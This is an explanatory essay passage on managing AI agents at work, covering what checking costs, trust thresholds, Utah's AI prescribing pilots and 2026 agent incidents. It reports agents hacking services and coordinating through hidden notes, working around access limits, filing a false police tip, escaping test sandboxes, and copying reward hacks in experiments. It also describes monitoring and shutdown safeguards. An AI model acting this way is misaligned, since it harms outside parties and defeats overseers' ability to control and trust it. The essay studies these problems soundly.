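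Employees have responded by doing more "meta-work", such as writing instructions for groups of agents, monitoring them or having one review another. Its share of sessions rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. These figures are a rough measure of what people use Claude for, because they come from an automated classifier that judged 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. Some press accounts wrongly reported the 22% as a share of employees' time.

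Part of the burden comes from agents that are bad at asking for help. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared them to small children who want a juice box opened as urgently as they want help with a bleeding finger. The agents have no information about what else the engineer is dealing with. This seems fixable, and some employees have already built an agent that sorts the other agents' requests.

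Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that outside researchers told the Guardian they doubted the motives behind the study and its framing, with Anthropic expected to list its shares soon. Anthropic has published charts and totals but no raw data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis. The company also tripled in size within a year, and it doesn't pay customer prices for the agents it uses because it makes them itself. It is an extreme case, and other companies may stop well short of six to one.

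### More than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. They converted the output to words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Non-technical employees would need about half the working week. Hochstein lists the figures by department, which vary greatly. The last two columns below show how much of the output an employee could read in a full week, and in a more realistic ten hours.

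| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share read in 40 hours | Share read in 10 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing and communications | 12 | All | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | All | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 93% | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 9% | 2% |

If reading this year's output takes 20 hours a week and reading time grows in proportion to output, one doubling fills a 40-hour week. After that, each further doubling halves the share that anyone can read. Hiring more readers only postpones this, since the company would have to double its staff every time output doubled. Engineers passed this point long ago, since they would need 424 hours to read a week's text and a week has only 168.

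A company needs a good way of choosing which of its AI agents' text to skip, and that depends on how far it trusts the agents. Much of the text consists of abandoned drafts and working notes, and no manager reads every email the staff send.

Skipping checks seems to have done little visible damage so far. Dominguez reports that Anthropic's engineers were no more likely to delete or reverse an agent's code than their own handwritten code from the same month and folder. However, the test for deleted code covers only the first 90 days, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years.

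### A race between two costs

The delay before mistakes come to light is central to the best-developed theory of this problem. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that what limits an economy full of agents is the human capacity to check their work. They build the argument on two costs, which in the simpler version of their model are

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power

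cost to verify = reviewer's wage × time until mistakes show ÷ reviewer's experience.

Computing power here includes the knowledge that agents can draw on. When it doubles, the cost of automating each task halves. Nothing in the second formula improves as quickly. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to show up, and reviewers gain experience over a career.

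Suppose a reviewer earns $50 an hour and has an experience of 5 in the model's units. Checking then costs $10 for every hour that a mistake would stay hidden. If the firm will spend at most $40 on checking a task, it can check only tasks whose mistakes would show within four hours.

A firm uses an agent when the agent costs less than a person's wage, and checks the result when checking fits its budget. These two conditions divide all work into four zones.

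| | The firm can afford to check | The firm can't afford to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **An agent is cheaper** | Safe industrial zone, such as matching payments to invoices | Runaway risk zone, such as drafting a twenty-year supply contract |
| **A person is cheaper** | Artisan zone, such as mending a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone, such as choosing a chief executive |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, and less experienced reviewers move them from left to right. If experience in the example falls from 5 to 2.5, the firm can check only tasks whose mistakes show within two hours. Tasks whose mistakes take between two and four hours to show then move into the runaway risk zone, although neither the tasks nor the agents have changed.

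Firms will often use agents in that zone anyway, because the saving is immediate and the loss may come later or fall on somebody else. Catalini and colleagues use the term "counterfeit utility" for work that passes every test and looks valuable until the fault appears. They calculate it by multiplying the volume of agents' work by the share nobody has checked and by the share that has drifted from what people wanted. If agents do 1,000 hours of work, 40% goes unchecked and 10% has drifted, the firm gets 40 hours of counterfeit work.

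Catalini and colleagues think that keeping a human in the loop to approve or correct what agents do is unstable, because it uses up the expertise it depends on. Whenever an expert corrects an agent, the correction can become training data for the next agent. They call this the codifier's curse. An expert who refuses to take part gains little, since a rival with similar knowledge will probably do the work for the money. Meanwhile, agents take over the routine work through which juniors used to become experts, so nobody replaces the experts who leave.

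They also treat alignment, or how closely agents do what people intend, as something that wears away without upkeep. In the model it settles at

alignment = oversight ÷ (oversight + drift × gap),

where the gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If those shares are 80% and 40%, the gap is 0.4. With drift set at 1 and people spending a tenth of their time on oversight, alignment settles at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With half their time it settles at 0.56. So five times the oversight buys less than three times the alignment, and a wider gap would lower both figures.

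This seems right in direction, and Anthropic's figures on waiting and managing fit it. The sizes are much less certain, because the formula for checking exaggerates the cost of slow feedback. A lawyer may need only an afternoon to review a contract whose flaws would take five years to appear, but the formula counts five years of the lawyer's time, divided by experience. Catalini and colleagues defend this by arguing that the reviewer remains answerable for all that time. But being answerable for a contract doesn't take up all of a lawyer's working hours, and a firm may be able to insure against part of the risk.

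The codifier's curse doesn't necessarily make a firm less safe. An agent trained on experts' corrections should make fewer of the mistakes they corrected, so there is less to check and the experts lose work.

### Agents that check agents

When people are too slow or expensive to check everything, the obvious substitute is another agent. Agents cost less to run as the price of computing falls, so they will become cheaper than human reviewers for more and more tasks. Some Anthropic employees already have one agent review another's output.

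A checker built like the agent it checks may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and an AI checker catches 80% of the errors it can detect. If checkers miss errors independently, two of them leave only four. Now suppose half the errors are blind spots, which every copy of the model misses. The table compares the two cases and adds a human reviewer who catches only 40% of errors of either kind.

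| Who checks | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if half are shared blind spots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 100 | 100 |
| One AI checker | 20 | 60 |
| Two AI checkers | 4 | 52 |
| Five AI checkers | Fewer than 1 | 50 |
| One AI checker and one person | 12 | 36 |

A second AI checker is better than the person if the AI checkers miss errors independently, but the person is better if they share blind spots. This holds even though the person catches only half as many of the errors an AI can see as an AI checker does. Adding more AI checkers after the second achieves almost nothing, but a manager who sees five approvals on a document will probably feel very safe, which Catalini and colleagues call false confidence.

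The value of human checking therefore depends heavily on what share of errors AI checkers have in common. Catalini and colleagues assume the penalty for shared errors is large, but they don't measure it. Some evidence supports this assumption. Models in Epoch AI's tests preferred their own output to better human work, and the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did. But neither result shows how often two models miss the same error. A firm could estimate this by planting errors in agents' work and recording which errors each checker misses. The estimate would be optimistic, because people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

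Firms can reduce the overlap by using a checker from a different developer, which may have different blind spots. They can also use mechanical tests, such as a program that verifies a mathematical proof step by step and doesn't share the blind spots of the model that wrote it. But such a program can't check whether the theorem is the one people needed, and a software test covers only what its author thought to test. Catalini and colleagues count such a test as part of the agents' work once it exists, which leaves people to look for whatever the tests miss. That job gets smaller but harder as tests improve, and it requires people who know the work well.

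### Where the supervisors come from

People learn a job well mostly by doing it. A junior programmer learns how large systems fail by fixing small bugs for a few years. Catalini and colleagues note that juniors who work beside experts also learn which details an expert ignores, which is difficult to teach any other way. If agents fix the small bugs, the firm saves a salary now but may lack a senior programmer in ten years. Catalini and colleagues call this problem the missing junior loop.

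Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires at Anthropic, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. In other departments they still make up about a quarter of hires. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) cites an April 2026 survey in which about one in three managers of machine-learning teams and about one in five managers of software engineers said AI had reduced their hiring.

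However, these are shares of a workforce that tripled, while technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of it. If those changes cover about the same period, then for every 100 people the company originally employed, it had about 13 junior technical staff and now has about 24. Anthropic probably employs more junior engineers than it used to, even though it now prefers seniors. Very few other companies can triple in size, so the same preference would leave them with fewer juniors.

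The best-known evidence on the wider economy is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which analyses payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 and finds no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no such gap. The same researchers' summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), reports that the gap was 15% a year earlier. It has widened mainly because firms hire fewer young people, and very little because more of them leave. Anthropic heard much the same in interviews at 58 companies.

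The 19% gap overstates the loss of future supervisors because nearly half of it reflects growth in less exposed occupations. Since November 2022, the number of young people employed in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 11%, while the number in less exposed ones has grown by about 10%. Employment in the first group has therefore fallen by about 19% relative to the second (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). The 11% fall matters more for the supply of experienced accountants or programmers in 2036.

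Critics have offered other explanations for the gap, including that firms cut hiring because borrowing became expensive when interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just as ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that this doesn't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. The gap has also kept widening since rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms.

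Other doubts are harder to dismiss, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list several themselves. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before generative AI was in wide use. They say they can't yet tell how much of the pattern AI caused.

Other studies don't settle the matter. Dominguez cites Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, who followed 62 million US workers and found that junior employment at firms adopting AI began to fall behind that at other firms in early 2023. This supports the link with AI, but the date is suspiciously early, because few firms could have automated much junior work within months of ChatGPT's release. The Decoder reports that a study of 25,000 Danish workers found no measurable change in pay or hours despite heavy use of AI. This is more reassuring for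 people who already have jobs than for those looking for their first.

The supply of supervisors depends more on how many young people enter an occupation than on why the number changes. If fewer start because of interest rates, the occupation will still have fewer experienced people later.

The payroll data also show that employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on written-down, teachable knowledge, and has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge acquired through practice. Firms seem to want more of the knowledge that comes only from practice, while giving beginners fewer chances to acquire it.

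### How soon a shortage would appear

The model of Catalini and colleagues gives a rough idea of the timing. In its simplest form, people gain experience from the time they spend on hands-on work or practice, and lose a fixed share of it each year. Left alone, experience settles at

experience = (time on work + time on practice) ÷ yearly rate of loss.

Suppose people in a profession spend 60% of their time on hands-on work and do no separate practice, and the profession loses 10% of its experience a year as people forget things and retire. Its experience eventually levels off. If agents then cut hands-on work to 15% of people's time, experience will eventually fall to a quarter of that level, but slowly. It will still be at 70% after five years and 53% after ten.

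The delay matters more than the made-up numbers. A firm that stopped hiring juniors in 2026 would hardly notice for several years, but might be badly short of supervisors in the mid-2030s. It may not need many by then, though. If agents keep improving as fast as they have on freelance projects, they could do most computer-based work reliably before 2030, and the jobs those juniors would have moved into would no longer exist.

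Firms that stop training juniors are in effect betting on that outcome. If agents stall at a level where they still need close supervision, these firms will compete for the same few experienced people. The resulting rise in wages will encourage firms to train beginners again, but the beginners will need years to become useful. Supervisors could then earn very well for a decade while much of the agents' work goes unchecked. Mixed work would pass the pay test for the few people with the skills, but fail the decisions test wherever there are too few of them.

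### Losing a skill by not using it

Experienced people can lose expertise too. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to the operator, whose main tasks become watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But even a keen observer can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And when the operator does have to take over, the situation is probably unusual and difficult, and the operator is out of practice.

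Bainbridge also noticed that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation would not get that chance. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were in the position she described. Her paper helped to found Hochstein's field, cognitive systems engineering, whose practitioners hold that automation changes people's work more than it reduces it.

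There is much more argument about this effect than measurement. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning with AI, found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI, before and after their four centres in Poland introduced it to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months afterwards.

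That is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). For every 1,000 patients examined without AI, about 60 fewer would learn that they had an adenoma. The drop is striking because the doctors were experienced and it happened so quickly.

The speed of the drop is also a reason for caution, since skills built over many years don't usually fade in a few months. The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the result. For instance, if doctors saved the AI for patients they considered high-risk, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The drop remained after a statistical adjustment for other factors, but the adjustment can't rule this out. A better study would randomly assign doctors to use the AI or not, then test all of them without it a year later.

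If the effect is real, how much it matters depends on how often people must work without the AI or overrule it. A hospital whose AI never fails loses little when its doctors get worse at working alone. But a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes always needs to be able to work alone, because they can't rely on the AI's judgement when checking it.

### Training people to check work they no longer do

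Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impractical. Airlines train pilots for emergencies in simulators because practising them on passenger flights would be dangerous. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to make such practice much cheaper and to extend it to office work. A trainee auditor could examine a hundred invented frauds in a year, more than most auditors see in a career.

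In the same model, people whose hands-on work has fallen to 15% of their time would have to spend another 45% on simulated practice to keep their experience at 6. They would be learning for as many hours as before, but three-quarters of those hours would produce nothing the firm could sell. If an hour in the simulator teaches only three-quarters as much as an hour of real work, practice would take up 60% of their time. Few employers would pay for this voluntarily. It would become affordable if the firm needed only a handful of supervisors, or if simulated practice taught more per hour than real work, as Catalini and colleagues hope.

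A cheaper method is to let apprentices review agents' drafts beside a senior colleague. Each marks what is wrong with a draft, and they then discuss the differences. The firm gets a second check on the draft and a record of how often the apprentice is right. It is unclear, though, whether people learn as much from correcting drafts as from writing them. Students who read worked solutions, for example, often can't solve the next problem unaided.

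The method also uses the senior's attention, which is already scarce. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2025) quotes a senior engineer at Anthropic who said junior colleagues come with questions less often. The engineer accepted that AI answers technical questions faster and better. But a junior who asks a person may find out that they asked the wrong question, and the senior finds out what the junior doesn't understand.

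All of this matters more if directing an agent takes expertise, and Anthropic's Peter McCrory thinks it takes a good deal. He told Axios (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026) that Claude can produce an overview of a body of research in minutes, but that the overview's value depends on whether the user can evaluate it. He added that Claude tends to struggle most on the most complex tasks people give it, where human direction is most valuable.

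Hiring managers at his own company seem to partly disagree. Wilmers and colleagues used a classifier to analyse interviewers' notes on thousands of people hired since 2024. Comments on candidates' autonomy and judgement became more common, while comments on their knowledge of a particular technical field made up a smaller share. One manager wanted people who could move between fields, because it is hard to predict where the next model will be weak.

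Most people develop judgement by doing detailed work and getting some of it wrong. Quiroz-Gutrierez describes a product design team at Anthropic that used to write short text for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page. In spring 2026 the team handed this work to AI and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Its members could presumably recognise a bad greeting because they had written so many greetings themselves. A new recruit would start without that experience, and might be just as good at spotting bad ones or much worse. A firm could test this by giving novices and veterans the same agent and the same flawed drafts, and counting the flaws each group misses.

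Even a firm that knew the answer might not act on it, because training a junior costs money now and a competitor can hire them as soon as they become good. According to Token Runner, Anthropic offers its existing staff shares in the company, an early-warning system for jobs at risk, and moves to other departments. The company acknowledges in its own report that "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

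## How organisations come to trust agents, and lose that trust

A firm short of experienced reviewers has to let some of its agents' work go out unchecked. In practice, trusting an agent means deciding which work to leave unchecked. A manager may be wary of an agent in general and still let it send payment reminders without review, because a bad reminder does little harm.

### When to stop checking

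It makes sense to skip a check when

chance of failure × loss from a failure < cost of the check.

If a check costs $50 and a failure costs $10,000, checking breaks even at a failure rate of 0.5%. The firm should therefore keep checking until the agent succeeds more than 99.5% of the time. At a 99% success rate, each unchecked task has an expected loss of $100, twice the cost of a check.

The loss has to include any damage done before someone notices the failure, along with any lawsuit. The rule also depends on the check catching every failure. If the reviewer catches half of them, the check prevents only half the loss, and the firm can stop paying for it once the agent reaches 99% reliability.

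The firm also needs evidence that the agent is this good. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 600 tasks without a failure (0.995^600). So if an agent completes 600 without failing, the firm can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.5%. For failure-free runs of other lengths, three divided by the number of tasks gives roughly the same 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

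| Loss from one failure | Success rate needed to skip a $50 check | Trials needed without a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | 90% | 29 |
| $10,000 | 99.5% | about 600 |
| $1 million | 99.995% | about 60,000 |

Checking 600 tasks costs $30,000. If the agent's true failure rate is 0.1%, each unchecked task saves $40 on average, and the firm recovers this cost after 750 more tasks. In the bottom row, the 60,000 trials would cost $3 million, and few firms make that many million-dollar decisions. People may therefore keep checking rare, expensive decisions long after agents have become good at them, because nobody can collect enough evidence to justify stopping.

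The test is hard for good agents to pass. An agent with a failure rate of 0.25%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 600 trials without a failure. One failure raises the required number of trials to about 950, and two raise it to about 1,260. A firm that cares only about its average result could stop sooner. If it began by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, its average estimate would fall below 0.5% after about 200 trials without a failure.

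An agent's record is a reason to trust it only if future cases resemble past ones. A firm that gains a new kind of customer, connects the agent to another database or switches to a newer model has changed the cases or the agent, and it is hard to say how much of the old record still applies.

### Acne cream in Utah

In October 2026, Utah authorised Nolla Health to let an AI system prescribe acne treatment. *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026) describes a pilot that loosens oversight in stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect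 or that the system has escalated.

The system can move up a stage only if it agrees with physicians 95% of the time, causes no serious adverse events, and receives the state's written approval. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the arrangement with the company lasts twelve months, and the state doesn't endorse the technology.

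A hundred patients is enough to catch a bad system. If physicians would agree with only 90% of its prescriptions in the long run, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. The evidence on rare harm is weaker, because 500 patients without a serious adverse event would only put the rate below about 0.6%. That seems reasonable for acne cream, where most mistakes would mean a wasted tube or sore skin, but it would be far too little evidence for chemotherapy. Physicians can also disagree with the system without it being wrong. Having two physicians in the first stage should show how often they disagree with each other, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement.

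The 10% sample is better at catching frequent errors than rare ones. With 1,000 prescriptions a month, the physician would read 100. If 2% of prescriptions were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them in 87% of months, compared with only 39% if 0.5% were wrong.

Utah had already tried a similar scheme for renewing prescriptions, run by Doctronic. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% of later ones, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Even 250 renewals without a mistake would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.2%. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, Deseret News (2026) reports. That rate would be too low in the $10,000 example, though many disagreements over a renewal must cost far less than $10,000.

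In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the renewal pilot. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The programme has grown since. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review.

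In November the state's AI office published a draft law on such systems. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a review counts as meaningful only if a licensed clinician assesses the system's output for that particular patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, only the first stage of the acne pilot has meaningful review. In the second stage, physicians still read every case, but by then a patient may have used the wrong cream for a week.

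### Agents that went outside their tests

Utah's stages work if a physician reading the system's output would notice its failures. But the incidents that most damaged trust in 2026 involved agents doing things nobody had thought to watch for.

The most serious incident was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had organised on a message board that the company did not know about. OpenAI first said the models were looking for secret information to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days at OpenAI's offices, found that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test would be scored.

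Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named, and that they had been leaving one another notes for months. OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only on the "highest risk workloads". In terms of the rule above, it had skipped the check on its other workloads and underestimated the possible loss.

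Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on outside servers, submitting sensitive forms and working around data access restrictions. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, where the model submitted a false tip on 18 July. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and buying anything, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it, and the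 police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Persistence is also much of what makes an agent worth paying for, because an agent that stops at every obstacle needs a person nearby all day. Employers want an agent that tries another way when it is blocked but can tell which restrictions it must not work around. A record of finished tasks doesn't show whether an agent can tell the difference.

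### Good alone, worse in a group

Firms that test an agent usually test one copy at a time. Two experiments published in November 2026 suggest that the results of such tests may not apply when agents work together.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code merely to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish honestly. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that could see what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

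In the first round, when agents had no example to follow, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling the teams that any code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents in teams without it.

Catching cheats helped less than a manager might hope. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code still cheated. Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the cheat had passed, compared with 82% if it showed the cheat as accepted.

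Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in a separate experiment, where agents did both problems in one conversation, 70% of those that had seen cheating accepted cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

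Vaid planted most of the first cheats, every task was programming, and most of the 20,111 agents were copies of one OpenAI model. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Choosing a different model therefore reduced cheating more than any of the warnings did, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model.

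In the second experiment, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. None of the agents broke a rule. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average.

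The program couldn't meet both the safety and cost goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient across all 100. The agents had to decide how much to prioritise safety over cost, and the teams mostly gave safety less weight than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the team's program missed 59 more of every 100 sepsis patients than the single agent's program did. With the much older Opus 4.1, it missed about five more.

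A better model doesn't always have a wider gap. In the second task, recommending news articles, the goal of avoiding misinformation conflicted with that of attracting readers. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 percentage points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An employer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's general ability or from its behaviour on the other task.

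Srinivasan and colleagues blame diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, though for much less in the news task. The agents were also partly following instructions, since an agent assigned to program one module wrote that module.

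Group chats and mutual review, which a manager might try first, did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This brought teams up to or close to the level of a single agent working alone in nearly every case. The fix takes little effort, although Srinivasan and colleagues tested it only on Anthropic's models.

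A firm that has watched one agent complete 600 tasks knows less than it thinks about how nine such agents will work as a team. The team needs its own trials, with the instructions, shared files and division of labour it will have at work.

### One failure, every copy

When an employee fakes an expense claim, the employer learns a lot about that employee but little about the others. When one copy of a model does something similar, the employer has to wonder about every copy, because they all have the same training and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

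The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The other 34 runs stayed within bounds, so copies of a model don't all fail on the same test, but the problem wasn't limited to a single copy.

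The delegation rule understates this risk because it applies to one task at a time. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance per day of a failure that costs $10,000. The expected loss is $10,000 a day. If the failures are independent, the firm will lose more than $50,000 in a day less than once in a thousand days. If they all have the same cause, the firm will lose nothing on 999 days out of 1,000 and $10 million on the other. That loss would bankrupt a firm with $5 million in reserve, even though the same firm could absorb the losses from independent failures. When failures might share a cause, the rule should use the loss from all of them happening at once.

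Shared weights also help an agent earn trust. A thousand copies can complete 600 trials in a morning, and the results count for every copy, whereas each new employee has to build a record from scratch. Firms can therefore come to trust a model much faster than they could trust a person, and can lose that trust just as fast.

How much an incident should count against other copies of the same model depends on its cause. A company using the model to match invoices has little to worry about if the cause was a badly set up test, but if training taught the model to get round obstacles, the problem could appear anywhere. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned fix would deal with the cause.

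Anthropic has tried to find out how common Claude's worst misbehaviour is. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and it gained access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of 141,000 transcripts, which found three of these cases. The company found the fourth in August, among transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, which would have taken one person about 77 working years at a minute each. The scan found no further cases as serious, which is reassuring if Claude can recognise misbehaviour like its own.

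### Rejecting a good agent and relying on a bad one

Suppose an agent completes 600 tasks without a failure and gets the 601st wrong. The observed failure rate is now about 0.17%, and the highest rate the firm can't rule out with 95% confidence has risen from 0.5% to about 0.8%. If a failure costs $10,000, the cautious response is to bring back the $50 check for roughly another 350 tasks, which costs $17,500. If the agent gets all of those right, the firm can once again stop checking.

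Many managers would drop the agent instead. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even after seeing it outperform a human forecaster. Those models were much simpler than today's agents, so people may react differently to an agent that can explain its mistake and apologise. If managers still give the work back to employees, and those employees fail at 1% of the same tasks, they would make ten mistakes in every 1,000 tasks, compared with fewer than two for the agent at its observed rate. The extra failures would cost about $83,000.

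When an agent fails only once in 200 tasks, it is hard for its reviewer to keep reading carefully. Suppose a check that caught every mistake would be worth $50. If the reviewer's catch rate drops from 80% to 20%, the value of the check falls from $40 to $10. The firm still pays for the check, and its records look better than before because the reviewer misses more mistakes and so reports fewer.

This also undermines the trial arithmetic. If the reviewer would have noticed only half of the failures, 600 trials without a reported failure put the true failure rate below 1%, not 0.5%. The firm may then rely on inadequate checks and stop reviewing an agent that isn't good enough.

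The same people can trust an agent too much in some cases and too little in others, as the radiologists who used CheXpert did. Telling staff to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would correct one mistake but make the other worse. It would help more to tell them how often the agent has been right on similar cases at the same level of confidence.

Organisations make similar mistakes about the setup an agent runs in. OpenAI believed that its agents were isolated from one another, and the people running Anthropic's tests believed that Claude had no internet access. Both relied on these untested beliefs instead of checking the agents.

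### Safeguards or withdrawal

Organisations have so far responded to incidents mainly by adding safeguards. The withdrawals have been narrow, and some of them explicitly temporary.

OpenAI paused some aspects of training for two weeks, the first time it had done so over safety. Forlini reports that in mid-August its largest planned training runs of one kind were still on hold, though smaller runs and work on customer products had continued. The company isolated its tests more strictly and added AI monitoring that raises the computing needed for parts of training by about 20%. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". An unreleased model, which had no part in the break-in, had also become good enough at hacking that company policy required a pause.

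Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system Anthropic also built to watch for agents trying to escape a test. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The UK institute, like Anthropic, kept its agents but took away a permission. It no longer gives models internet access as standard in its hacking tests.

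Even Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, concluded that it needed more AI. Its security team had used its own agents to detect and stop the attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

Cost probably explains much of this. An agent costs $0.20 per invoice. If automatic monitoring added a fifth, the cost would rise to $0.24, whereas two minutes of human checking would raise it to $1.20. After an incident, another layer of software is usually the cheapest way to restore confidence, and giving the work back to people is among the most expensive.

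These examples come mostly from AI developers, who can hardly give up agents because their business depends on them. An ordinary employer can cancel a subscription without announcing it. Business use of AI was still rising in late 2026, but the surveys don't separate agents from chat assistants, so the figures may miss firms that have withdrawn agents. The incidents happened during tests or internal use, and several of the tests ran without the safeguards that customers get, so customers of OpenAI and Anthropic could assume that their own agents were different. Trust would face a harder test if a widely used agent made the same costly mistake at hundreds of companies in one week.

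OpenAI's new safeguards leave some decisions to people. Automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they must pause the run immediately. A few people on call can stop thousands of agents, though the agents may keep running for an hour after the monitors detect a problem.

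## Who answers when an agent causes harm

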